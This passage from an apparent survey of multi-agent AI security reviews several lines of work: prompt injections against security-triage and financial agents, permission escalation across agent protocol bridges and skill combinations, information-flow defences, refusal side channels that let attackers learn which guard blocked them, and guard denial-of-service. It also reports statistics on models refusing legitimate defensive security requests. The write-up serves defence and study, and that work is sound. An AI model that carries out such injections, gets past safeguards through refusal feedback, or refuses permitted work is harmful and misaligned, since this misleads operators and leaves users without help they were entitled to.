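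If an evidence agent repeats the attacker's file name as a fact, better hand-offs will pass on the same false claim unchanged. A provenance label helps only if a later agent uses it to give an outsider's claim less weight. Cao and Dou didn't test whether later agents do this.

#### Typed messages

A typed message has separate fields for different kinds of information, so an agent doesn't have to work out which parts of a paragraph are evidence. For example, AIDA's search code labels each result as records found, no records found or search failed, so a failed search can't be mistaken for an absence of suspicious activity. The shop could add fields for the evidence agent's inference and the records that support it.

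The agent filling in those fields may still be wrong or under an attacker's influence. A digital signature doesn't solve this. Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM* that a signature identifies the sender, whose claims are the ones in doubt. Ghosh proposes that a separate service record what agents do in a log the agents can't write to. A receiving agent checks each claim against that log and marks it proven, unproven or failed, and it never marks a claim proven on an agent's own report alone.

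Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. A common protocol for messages between agents accepted all 712. Ghosh's protocol accepted 10, all of which relied on real events that no longer reflected the current situation, such as a software test that passed before someone changed the code. Ghosh wrote both the benchmark and the protocol, so independent tests might find other weaknesses.

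This protocol would help most with claims such as "I searched the login records" or "an analyst approved this". It would help less with a decision to close an alert, which often depends on there being no sign of an attack. Ghosh acknowledges that the protocol can't prove an absence, because the sender chooses which records to show. The protocol would also correctly confirm that a log contains a user-agent string, even if the attacker wrote that string to mislead readers.

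Tracing a verdict back to its sources is still hard to test. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agent systems, found that none of the benchmarks it catalogued evaluates the complete chain.

### Deliberate attacks on triage

An attacker can choose text that survives the hand-offs, so deliberate attacks could succeed more often than the error rates from Cao and Dou or Tsegai and colleagues would suggest. Few published tests aim prompt injections directly at security triage. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that CORTEX may be sensitive to such injections but don't test it. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, places injections in alerts, logs and tickets, and counts wrongly dismissing a security warning as one of the harms.

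Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested only GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. They used synthetic log entries, with 120 malicious entries for each condition, and added misleading text to fields that an outsider can write to. An attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign or, when summarising, left out or played down the malicious activity.

| Misleading text | Task | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Marked fields and restricted output |
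|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of authority | Classify | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Imitation of the system's formatting | Classify | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| False claim of authority | Summarise | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Imitation of the system's formatting | Summarise | 96% | 75% | 38% |

Direct instructions to ignore the task never made the model classify an attack as benign, so a developer who tested only such instructions would have thought the model was safe. The results for summaries matter more for a chain of agents, because agents often pass summaries to one another. In the condition where 96% of attacks succeeded, no summary explicitly labelled an attack as benign, so a check that looked only for that label would have missed every successful attack.

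An attacker may not need an injection if the system relies on a field they control. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested agents that decide whether an email is phishing. Some of the best instructions told the agent to check whether the sender's domain matched the links in the email. When attackers registered a matching domain, agents with these instructions lost up to half their recall. AIDA's instructions also give weight to warning signs in an alert's own text. An attacker could disguise those signs to avoid escalation or add them to harmless traffic to fill the queue, though Tsegai and colleagues tested neither.

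#### Injections between agents

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) attacked a complete six-agent system, though its job was to analyse financial documents. They ran 50 versions of each of 14 attacks on three models, all now old, and reported the highest success rate for each attack. On average, attacks through tool outputs succeeded 43% of the time and attacks through messages between agents 31%. Four defences together reduced the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, according to the paper, although the rates it gives for each category average about 3.2%. The attacks didn't adapt to the defences.

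Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording their origin cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising because some of those attacks come from a compromised agent that belongs to the system and would normally have a valid signature. The origin records may have contributed more to the drop than the signatures, or the tests may have used messages without valid signatures. A developer shouldn't expect signatures alone to stop an agent from passing on a false claim that it has accepted.

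#### What the final agent should read

If the reasoning agent in the shop's system receives only summaries, it can't detect what they omit. Giving it the original records lets it check the summaries, but also exposes it directly to the attacker's text. Separating the shop's own records from text an outsider could have written reduces this risk, as it does for the judge of refunds, but labeling the two kinds of text doesn't remove it by itself.

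Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. The shop's code could then refuse to close an alert if every cited field contains text an outsider could have written. An entry in the software inventory would count as support for closing the invoice viewer alert, but the attachment's file name would not. The agent could still misread the inventory, but the attacker would need more than a convincing file name to get the alert closed.

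## Permissions that add up across agents and protocols

Demanding good evidence for a verdict protects one decision. It doesn't limit what several agents can do together with the permissions they already have.

Suppose the online shop adds two agents. A records agent can read customers' private files but can't send anything outside the shop. A mail agent can email anyone but can't open the files. The shop checks whether either agent can both read private data and send it out, and neither can. Later the shop lets the mail agent ask the records agent questions, so that emails can include order details. If a prompt injection in an incoming email makes the mail agent ask for a customer's home address and forward the answer, private data leaves the shop. Both agents stayed within their permissions, and the check on each was accurate, but nobody checked what the two could do together.

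### A proof with three capabilities

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. The proof starts with a set of capabilities and a list of rules of the form S → T, meaning that whoever has every capability in S also gains those in T. To find out what an agent with capabilities A can reach, one applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the results to A, and repeats until nothing new appears. The final set is the closure of A, written cl(A). If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, then

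A is safe when cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

The counterexample needs only three capabilities and one rule. Let u₁ be reading private files, u₂ be sending messages outside, and f be leaking private files, which is forbidden. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}, so

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each agent is safe alone and the two together are not. Joining two safe sets of capabilities can therefore produce an unsafe one.

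A graph of pairwise links, a common way to draw such systems, can't express this. Each arrow means that one capability is enough to obtain another, so anything two agents can reach together can be reached from a single capability that one of them already had. So cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and two safe agents always look safe together. A developer with such a graph can leave out the arrows to f and miss the danger, or draw an arrow from u₁ to f and wrongly classify every agent that reads private files as unsafe. The developer could fix the graph by adding a node for "has both u₁ and u₂", but would only think to do so after noticing the problem.

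#### What the theorem implies for real systems

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have known similar facts for decades. The theorem shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

Spera also concludes that no architecture relying only on checks of individual components can guarantee the safety of the whole, but this is too broad. Any subset of a safe set of permissions is also safe, so a developer can choose one safe set and give every agent permissions only from it. However many agents then work together, their combined permissions stay within that set. This makes the system less useful, because if any agent in the shop may read private files, none may send messages outside.

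The theorem also assumes that two combined agents pool everything they can do. If the records agent cannot pass data to the mail agent, either by message or through a shared file, the dangerous rule never applies. A reviewer therefore needs to know which agents can pass data to one another as well as what each may do.

A program can check a known group quickly by pooling its permissions and applying the rules, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule list. Writing the list is harder, because the program can't flag a combination that nobody thought to forbid.

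Spera looked for rules with more than one condition in 900 records of agents using several tools, and found them in 42.6%. Most such rules are presumably harmless, like the one in Spera's travel example that requires both a price and a visa check to book a flight. The figure is evidence that pairwise graphs misdescribe many real tasks, but it doesn't measure how often those tasks are dangerous. It also depends largely on an automated labelling rule, and Spera has results from only two of the four planned datasets.

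Another of the paper's theorems, which states that each added capability brings diminishing returns, is wrong. Spera bases a guarantee for a fast approximation method on it. In the counterexample, adding u₁ to nothing gains one capability, but adding it to u₂ gains two, u₁ and f. The main theorem doesn't depend on the faulty one.

### The bridge between two protocols

Agents from different developers communicate through protocols, which are shared rules for messages. For example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an agent find and use tools, and the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Software that uses both needs a bridge to carry data and authority between them.

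Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, tested what can go wrong at such bridges. They converted the written specifications of five protocols into mathematical models, joined the models in eight combinations, and wrote 43 security obligations that should still hold after the protocols are connected. One obligation might be that an agent never gains authority because a request crossed the bridge. A program called a model checker then searched for a sequence of permitted steps that broke each obligation. It found such a sequence, called a counterexample, for 30 of the 43.

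| Protocols joined | Obligations | Counterexamples | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | An agent ends up with more authority than its grant allows |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | An injection travels from one tool server to another |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Injected text leads to an action on the user's computer |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | The two protocols define authority differently |
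| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | A request gets around the user's consent |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender delivers unsafe content |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | A verified sender delegates too much |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as it passes between groups of agents |

When a bridge connects MCP to A2A, an injection can expand an agent's authority. A tool returns text containing the injection, and the bridge passes the text to an agent that coordinates others. That agent then gives another agent more authority than the recipient was originally granted. Neither protocol's log shows the whole sequence, because the bridge lies outside both. The attack combines a weakness in how MCP handles content with one in how A2A limits delegation, and neither protocol alone produces the growth in authority.

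The Agent Network Protocol has the strongest identity checks of the five protocols, but its two combinations failed three of four obligations. Like signatures in multi-agent triage, identity checks can establish who sent a message but don't make its contents safe.

#### Nobody's specification

Often neither protocol's specification covers the bridge between them. Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with a demonstration by the security firm Snyk, in which an agent read a hostile web page through one MCP server, opened a local file through another and sent the contents out. One server handled network access, the other converted files, and the host program chose which tools to call. No component was responsible for preventing web text from leading the agent to read a local file and send it out.

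The same gap makes these failures hard to repair. A maintainer can fix a faulty file check in one server, but a researcher who reports the whole sequence may find that every maintainer thinks their own part works as designed.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who was responsible for 35 controls in four of the protocols. Only one control with a direct security purpose, the Agent Network Protocol's identity check, had both a responsible party in the specification and enforcement in the official software. For 18 of the 32 gaps they found, the specification named a responsible party but the software gave that party no mechanism for carrying out the control. No protocol assigned responsibility for the security of bridges. In *AgentRFC*, a forerunner of this work, Zheng and Zhang (2026) proposed that protocols should meet a principle of "composition safety", meaning that security properties survive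 when protocols are joined.

The 30 failures among 43 obligations can't be used to estimate how many deployed systems are vulnerable, because the researchers chose the obligations, and some require more than the specifications guarantee. They also searched only small models, with at most 12 operations. This can show that a failure is possible under the rules, but the 13 obligations that held might still fail in a longer sequence. The researchers tested real software for only two of the eight combinations. Running two MCP servers together reproduced four failures. For MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, most of the evidence came from reading the source code, though one live test confirmed an injection.

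### Risky pairs of skills

Users create similar combinations when they install skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, scanned 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub for eight capabilities, such as reading files and contacting the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations of them. By themselves, 869 skills contained a forbidden combination, and the other 651 did not.

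Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs. In 47,075 of them (22.25%), the two skills together had a forbidden combination. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged pairs joined file reading with network access, as the shop's two agents did.

These pairs are structural candidates, meaning they appear to have what is needed for harm. Many are false positives, because the scanner matched words in a skill's documentation as well as its code, so a skill that only mentioned uploading data could count as able to send it. Wang and colleagues therefore checked a sample of 200 hits, each matching one pair to one forbidden combination. After weighting the sample, they estimated that 18.2% of all hits were real risks, with a 95% interval from 11% to 27%. This corresponds to about 4% of all pairs, if the hits on any one pair tend to be right or wrong together.

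Even the 18.2% depends on one reviewer, who saw the verdicts of two language models before judging and upheld all 159 on which the models agreed. The reviewer may have been right every time, but a blind check would be better evidence.

Wang and colleagues propose running a scan like this whenever a user installs a skill. The scan takes less than a millisecond, but it would produce many warnings. Five skills chosen at random from the 651 form 10 pairs. The scanner would flag 2.2 of these on average, although only about 0.4 would be real risks. Ten skills form 45 pairs, and the scanner would flag about 10. A user who sees that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

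#### What agents did with the skills

A "real risk" in that audit is a judgement about what two skills make possible. To observe behaviour, Wang and colleagues gave agents pairs of skills and asked them directly to download a program and run it. Of three older Claude models given the same pairs, Haiku 4.5 issued the full sequence of commands in all nine trials, Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight of nine, and Sonnet 4.6 always refused.

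In a follow-up test on six models from other companies, the request stayed the same and only the skills changed. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with the risky pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The risky pair did not make the models more likely to comply.

The six models in this control had no tools and could only write a response, so the control measured their willingness to help but not what they were able to do. If an attacker has already misled an agent, two skills together can give it more ways to cause harm without changing its willingness to help. The experiments don't show how often that happens.

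### Updates that are unsafe only together

Combinations also change over time. An agent's harness is the software around its model, including its memory, instructions, skills and tools, and some agents now update these parts from experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two updates, each harmless on its own. One adds Bob to a group that may see certain bank accounts, and the other adds an account to the ones that group may see. Together, they let Bob see an account that nobody meant to show him.

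The researchers looked for such failures in running agents. For each request, they ran an agent with no updates, with each of two updates alone, and with both. They kept only cases in which the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task after each update alone. Existing methods for self-improving agents generated the updates, and no attacker took part. In a second test with three updates, they kept only cases in which each update alone and each pair was safe.

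| Benchmark | Two updates: eligible cases | Unsafe together | Three updates: eligible cases | Unsafe together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, banking tasks | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | Too few to test | – |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

These 43 failures with two updates and 18 with three are observed behaviour, so they are stronger evidence than a scanner's candidates. They also show that testing every pair isn't enough, because every pair had been safe in the 18 failures with three updates.

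The percentages are less informative. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of one refund calculation, and the updates came from a pool of eleven, so the 22 failures may have only a few distinct causes. Some could also be due to chance. An agent that misbehaved at random in 1.5% of runs, whatever its updates, would be safe three times and unsafe the fourth in about 1.5% of eligible cases. The researchers reduced this risk by also requiring evidence from the run that the violation depended on both updates. They used only one model, Qwen3-32B, and say they weren't estimating how common such failures are in deployed systems.

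#### The cost of checking combinations

Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. If memory, instructions and tools each have 10 versions that might be active, there are 3 × 10² = 300 combinations of two and 10³ = 1,000 of three. One more version of any part adds 120 combinations, 20 of two and 100 of three.

Zhang and colleagues instead check combinations as they become active. Their monitor records which parts have interacted or plausibly could, and runs a safety check only when the agent's next action involves every part of a recorded combination. On AgentDojo, it reduced the failures from 22 to 2, compared with 1 when the system checked every action. It checked 34% of actions and added 33 seconds per task, compared with 104 for checking them all.

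The safety check used the same criterion as the benchmark to identify violations, so the test shows only that the monitor checks at the right moments. A deployed system would need a judge or a rule to recognise violations, and that judge or rule would miss some.

### Limiting what text can cause

Scanners and monitors depend on recognising a dangerous combination. The alternative is to limit what untrusted text can make an agent do, whether or not a detector flags the text.

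Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and making software carry the labels along. Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). One useful label is the set of people who may read a piece of data. If a program combines x and y, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A second label records whether the data is trusted, and a result counts as trusted only if all of its inputs were. These labels resemble the provenance labels used in triage, but ordinary code enforces them before each action.

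In the shop, a customer's file might be labeled as readable by staff and that customer. The records agent's answer inherits this label, so the mail agent can send it to the customer but not to a stranger. Both agents can keep their permissions because the code blocks the specific flow that would do harm.

Untrusted data is difficult to track through a language model because nobody can tell which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. Once an agent has read one untrusted email, the software has to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted, including its plans. Under strict rules, the agent would soon be unable to do anything important.

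#### Planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with CaMeL, a system that separates planning from untrusted data. Suppose an employee asks the shop's assistant to email an order's invoice to the customer who placed it.

A planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a short program that fetches the order, finds the customer's email address in it, fetches the invoice and emails it to that address. Ordinary code then runs the program. Finding the address may require reading a messy order note, so the code gives the note to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value in a fixed format. The code keeps labels on every value and checks the labels against the shop's policies before each tool call.

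An injection in the order note can't add a step, because the planning model never reads the note. It could still make the second model return the attacker's address, and with separation alone, the invoice would then go to the attacker. The labels prevent this because the code checks them before sending and blocks the email if the recipient isn't one of the invoice's permitted readers.

An adaptive attacker who finds better text can change the values that the second model returns but not the plan or the policies, so this protection doesn't depend on a detection rate.

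#### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is mostly in tasks that an agent can't plan in advance. For example, if an employee tells the agent to follow the instructions in a supplier's email, the steps are in untrusted text, and a system that doesn't take instructions from that text can't do the task.

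Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe a wider range of compromises in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. In the strictest of their six patterns, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. In another, a separate model reads each untrusted document and returns something as limited as yes or no, so that one hostile document can't affect how the system handles the others. They apply the patterns to ten example applications and describe what each can no longer do, but they don't measure the patterns on a benchmark. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current models and recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

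Later designs try to recover some of the lost flexibility. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a planner that can use earlier results to choose its next step. It stores untrusted results outside the planning model's context, which stays trusted until the task requires the model to read them.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance, because they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes out every possible branch of a task before the agent looks at anything. This kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. It also created a new weakness, since an attacker who can change what appears on the screen can steer the agent down the wrong branch of a legitimate plan.

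#### Permissions that can only shrink

Other designs restrict permissions as one agent delegates to another. In *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), each agent carries a signed credential, and every delegation can keep or remove permissions but never add any. The paper proposes this design but reports no measurements. If it works as intended, it would prevent the growth in authority that Zheng and colleagues found between MCP and A2A.

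Shrinking permissions at each delegation wouldn't by itself protect the shop from its two agents. An employee who may both read private files and send email could delegate one permission to each agent. Each agent then has fewer permissions than the employee, as the design requires, but together they have everything the employee had. Someone still has to control how the agents' permissions combine.

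### What these designs have to trust

Moving protection from the model into code adds parts that must work correctly. In CaMeL, these include the code that runs the plan, the policies, and the labels that tools attach to their results. If the shop's order system labels customers' notes as trusted, the policies will treat a note written by an attacker as the shop's own text. Attackers then have a reason to look for mislabelled sources, which may be easier to find than a prompt that fools a good detector.

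The design also assumes that the user's request, unlike other input, is safe for the planner to trust. That assumption fails when an employee pastes a supplier's email into the request. In a public support assistant, the user may be the attacker, so the policies also have to limit what the user can ask for.

Someone also has to write the policies, and strict policies block legitimate work. A system can ask the user to approve each blocked action, but frequent requests would bring back the problem of tired reviewers.

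An injection can cause harm without breaking any rule about data. If it makes the second model write a misleading summary, the employee may act on that summary even though the plan and every tool call were correct. The problem is worst in triage, where the main output is a written judgement.

Labels protect data only while the software handling it understands them. If the shop's mail agent belongs to another company, the reader list on a customer's file has to cross a bridge between protocols, and Zheng and colleagues found no specification that covers what happens there. If the list is lost, the receiving software has to treat the file as readable either by anyone (failing open) or by no one (failing closed).

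## Refusals: what they reveal and how they can harm users

A component that fails closed still returns a refusal, and anyone who can send requests can study it. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical safety, distinguishes three replies that a customer of a commercial model can observe: an ordinary answer, a refusal written by the model, and a block by the provider that prevents any answer. A customer who receives a block knows that something outside the model stopped the request.

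Response times can reveal which safeguard blocked a request even when the refusal's wording doesn't. An input classifier can block a request before the model writes anything, whereas an output classifier has to wait for some text. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning a leak through something other than the intended output.

### A lock that clicks

Suppose a combination lock has three dials with 100 positions each. If the lock gives no signal until the whole code is right, someone may need 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 tries to open it. If each dial clicks at its correct position, they can solve one dial at a time and need at most 100 + 100 + 100 = 300. With *n* dials of *k* positions, the maximum falls from *k*ⁿ to *n* × *k*. Hiding some of the signals still helps. If only the first dial clicks, the maximum is 100 + 100² = 10,100.

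When any component of a layered safeguard can block a request, a refusal that identifies the component responsible shows the attacker that the request got past every earlier one. The attacker can then keep what worked and change something else. If all refusals look alike, the attacker doesn't know what to change.

The lock analogy overstates the effect, because attackers don't try requests at random and the components are less independent than a lock's dials. Wording that gets past one component may cause another to block the request, or may make the model's answer less useful.

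McKenzie and colleagues' 71% success rate came from an attacker who could see which component had blocked each attempt. In a second test, the attacker lacked this information and prepared the attack on a different stack, but 33% of attempts still succeeded. The gap isn't an exact measure of the information's value, because the tests differed in other ways. The second attack used about 15 hours of computing on a graphics processor, compared with 507 for the first, which probably lowered its success rate. But the researchers also chose its final version by testing candidates on the target's separate components, which a real outsider couldn't do.

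At the time, Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4 showed which component had blocked a request, and McKenzie and colleagues found that an outsider could infer this for OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified the guards around test agents from responses alone. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports approximating the guards of three commercial systems. This is one reason McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to keep production guards separate from publicly available models, on which an attacker could practise.

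### What uniform refusals cost

McKenzie and colleagues also recommend making all refusals similar in form and response time. The guarded model can write the refusal even when a classifier made the decision. The software can hide timing differences by running a request through the remaining components even after one has flagged it.

Running the model even on blocked exchanges takes little extra compute on ordinary traffic. If classifiers block 0.05% of exchanges, this adds at most 0.05% to the number of model calls. But someone who deliberately sends requests that the stack will block triggers a full model run with each one.

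Running both stages of a cascade on every exchange would hide whether an exchange had been escalated, but it would take more compute. For Cunningham and colleagues' two-classifier cascade, compute would roughly triple, from the equivalent of 0.43 second-stage calls per exchange to 1.33.

A developer can instead delay the faster refusals until they take as long as the slower ones. This uses almost no compute, but users wait longer to learn that they need to rephrase a request. Some evidence on delays comes from a related problem, in which a cache shared between customers makes some replies faster and so reveals what another customer has sent. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that holds replies back until a target time. It calculates the target by adding a safety margin to the 97th percentile of response times for uncached requests. Within the range tested, longer delays gave slightly more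 protection and increased waiting time by a small, predictable amount. The defence wasn't designed for refusals, where the differences in time may be much larger.

#### Telling the user what went wrong

A uniform message also doesn't help an honest user, or an agent working for one, correct a request. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to raise a rent payment by the amount in a landlord's notice. An attacker has added a new bank account to the notice, and the guard blocks the payment. If the guard returns only a uniform message, the agent gives up and the rent payment stays at the old amount. But if the guard explains that a payee must appear in two records, the attacker can supply a second record.

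A better message includes the account used for the last payment and a reminder that the user asked to change only the amount. The agent can then correct the payment, and the message doesn't reveal a condition that an attacker could try to meet.

Man and colleagues developed a guard that learns to write messages like this. Over several rounds, a language model revised the guard's written instructions in response to an attacker that read every refusal. They then tested the guard on simulated tasks in which the attacker could alter the user's message and the results returned by the agent's tools. The table gives results for one combination of agent and guard.

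| Guard | Attack success | User's tasks completed under attack | User's tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Explanations, without the learned instructions | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| Explanations, with the learned instructions | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

Explanations written without the learned instructions helped attackers much more than users, even though the guard was prompted not to reveal how it detected attacks. Part of this effect may not depend on attackers reading the explanations, because explanations also raised attack success from 1.2% to 2.7% on another benchmark, where the attacks were fixed in advance. One possible reason is that a misled agent reads the explanation and finds another way to carry out the attacker's instruction.

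The learned instructions covered both the guard's decisions and its messages, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the messages. A separate test with a stronger guard kept the learned instructions for decisions and varied only the messages. The agent completed 60.1% of tasks under attack when the guard returned a fixed message and 86.1% when it wrote its own. Attack success was about 22% in both cases. The guard's own messages also reduced guard calls per completed task from 36.0 to 26.4, because the agent wasted fewer attempts.

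A fixed message therefore left these users much worse off without making them safer. However, Man and colleagues trained each version of the guard only once, and they acknowledge that an attacker who tailored attacks to the finished guard might find other weaknesses. The approach also depends on the user not being the attacker, which a public support assistant can't assume.

#### Finding the cause afterwards

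Refusals that look alike are harder to debug, and software sometimes fails to detect a refusal at all. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that part of its own software treated a model's refusal as an empty response and resent the request. When this happens, the operator pays for a second call and the user gets a misleading explanation.

A developer can hide the cause of a refusal from outsiders and still record it internally. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) describes a system that limits what an agent's skills may do. Its gate records the same reason whether the host software never allowed an action or one of the system's own rules blocked it, and separate code recalculates each decision to tell which. Of 1,473 refusals in the tests, this code attributed 798 to the host's limits and 675 to the system's rules. A support assistant could give each customer a random reference number that staff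 could use to look up the cause.

Outside testers don't have those records. The fixed message that let Zhang and colleagues tell a guard's blocks from a model's own refusals would let an attacker do the same. A company that makes its public refusals uniform could give approved testers a version that still identifies which component refused.

### Leaks about other people

A refusal can also reveal something about people other than the person who receives it. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti et al., 2023) points out that privacy research mostly studies models in isolation, although developers surround them with filters. Many systems have an output filter that stops the model from repeating its training data word for word. If that filter blocks a passage, an outsider has evidence that the passage was in the training data, a fact the developer may have wanted to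 keep private.

Debenedetti and colleagues found such leaks in several parts of a system, including the filters that clean training data. A tokenizer can also expose rare words from its training data. Some components can even reveal other users' private queries, which would be impossible with the model alone, if their decision about one person's request depends on what others have sent. A developer can avoid that dependence by keeping each account's records separate, but the stack then can't recognise a harmful task that someone has divided between accounts.

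Later work has looked for leaks through shared hardware. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tested whether a program could distinguish another program's refusals from its answers when the two used different graphics processors in the same machine. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on refusals and on answers, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.955 for a very small Qwen model, and between 0.65 and 0.82 in two of three runs for a larger one.

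Mistral-7B, which answered prohibited prompts at full length instead of refusing them briefly, produced no signal. Rewording a short refusal wouldn't remove this leak, because the observer never sees the words. The leak requires unusual conditions. The models had to keep some of their data in the machine's main memory, and requests had to arrive more than a second apart for the observer to separate them.

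### Harmless requests that get refused

False refusals can prevent people from doing legitimate work, including protective work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which people defended computer systems against attack. Models refused requests in 291 of them (12.2%). The rate was 19.5% for the model that the paper calls safety-focused, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open model.

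The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. The paper concludes that the models treat vocabulary as evidence of intent. That may be right, but it can't explain most of the refusals. The reported refusal rates imply that only about 5% of all requests contained such words, so roughly 87% of the refused requests didn't.

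#### A stack that refuses more than its parts

These results are for models on their own. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals for each of the seven components they placed around Vicuna, and then for the assembled stack. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the benchmark's harmful ones, and 400 from a second set that tests for excessive refusal. They counted a prompt as refused whether a component blocked it or the model declined to answer, since the user gets no answer either way.

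| Components in place | Matched harmless prompts refused | Second set refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly statistic | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard classifier | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
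| All seven, measured together | 83% | 99.5% |

The predicted refusals are the prompts that at least one component refused when tested alone. The assembled stack refused all of those and another 23 of the 100 matched prompts. It refused 398 of the 400 prompts in the second set.

If the seven components refused prompts independently, the predicted rate for the matched prompts would be

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r₇) = 81%

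where each r is one component's rate. The actual prediction of 60% is lower, so Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the components often refuse the same prompts. Part of that overlap comes from Vicuna, which refuses 8% with no components in place. If those are the same prompts each time, counting them once instead of seven times reduces the independent figure to about 68%. The components' own refusals therefore overlap less than the 81% suggests.

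#### Refusals that no component produces alone

The extra 23 refusals are possible only because two of the seven components change how the model generates its answer, rather than just reading the prompt and voting to allow or block it. The refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction, and the perturbation aggregator replaces the user's prompt with four slightly misspelt copies.

Suppose someone asks a harmless question about fireworks. With only the priming prompt, the model answers. With only the aggregator, the model refuses one of the four copies and answers the other three, so the aggregator returns an answer. With both, the model has been told to be cautious and also has to interpret misspelt text, so it may refuse three copies, and the aggregator would then return a refusal.

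Alotaibi and Ahmed give this kind of interaction as the cause. They add that the probes then read activations that the two components have already changed, but this doesn't fit their description, in which the probes run first. They don't report a false refusal rate for a stack without the two components, which would have tested the explanation directly.

Most of the added refusals brought little protection. The guard classifier alone stopped the genetic search almost as often as all seven components together, but it refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts, while all seven refused 83%. The other six components alone refused 82% of these prompts and let most of the attacks through.

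#### How far the numbers apply

A larger and newer model than Vicuna might handle a cautious instruction and misspelt text much better. The results from the second target, Llama-2, can't show whether this is true, because it refused half of the matched prompts before the researchers added anything. With all seven components added, it refused every prompt in both sets.

The prompts were also harder to classify than ordinary traffic. At the threshold meant to block about 1% of ordinary instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the matched harmless prompts. A developer who measures false alarms only on everyday requests could therefore badly underestimate how often the stack will refuse a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about malware.

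The production cascade with a probe flagged only 0.05% of all real exchanges. That figure counts every classifier flag, including any deserved ones, but not the model's own refusals, so it can't be compared directly with the 83%, which is the share of deliberately difficult harmless prompts that got no answer for any reason. The contrast does show that a stack of several components needn't refuse most of what it receives, provided that its developer tunes the components together on the traffic they'll handle.

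### Denial of service

An attacker may want the stack to refuse or delay other people's requests. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable without necessarily producing harmful output.

#### False alarms against other users

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) tested whether an attacker could make a guard block someone else's harmless requests. In their main scenario, the attacker has altered the template that the victim's software adds to each request. An attacker with access to the guard's parameters, which are public for Llama Guard 3, could get over 97% of requests blocked. In another scenario, the attacker tampers with the data that a developer uses for further training. Twenty tampered examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78% of requests.

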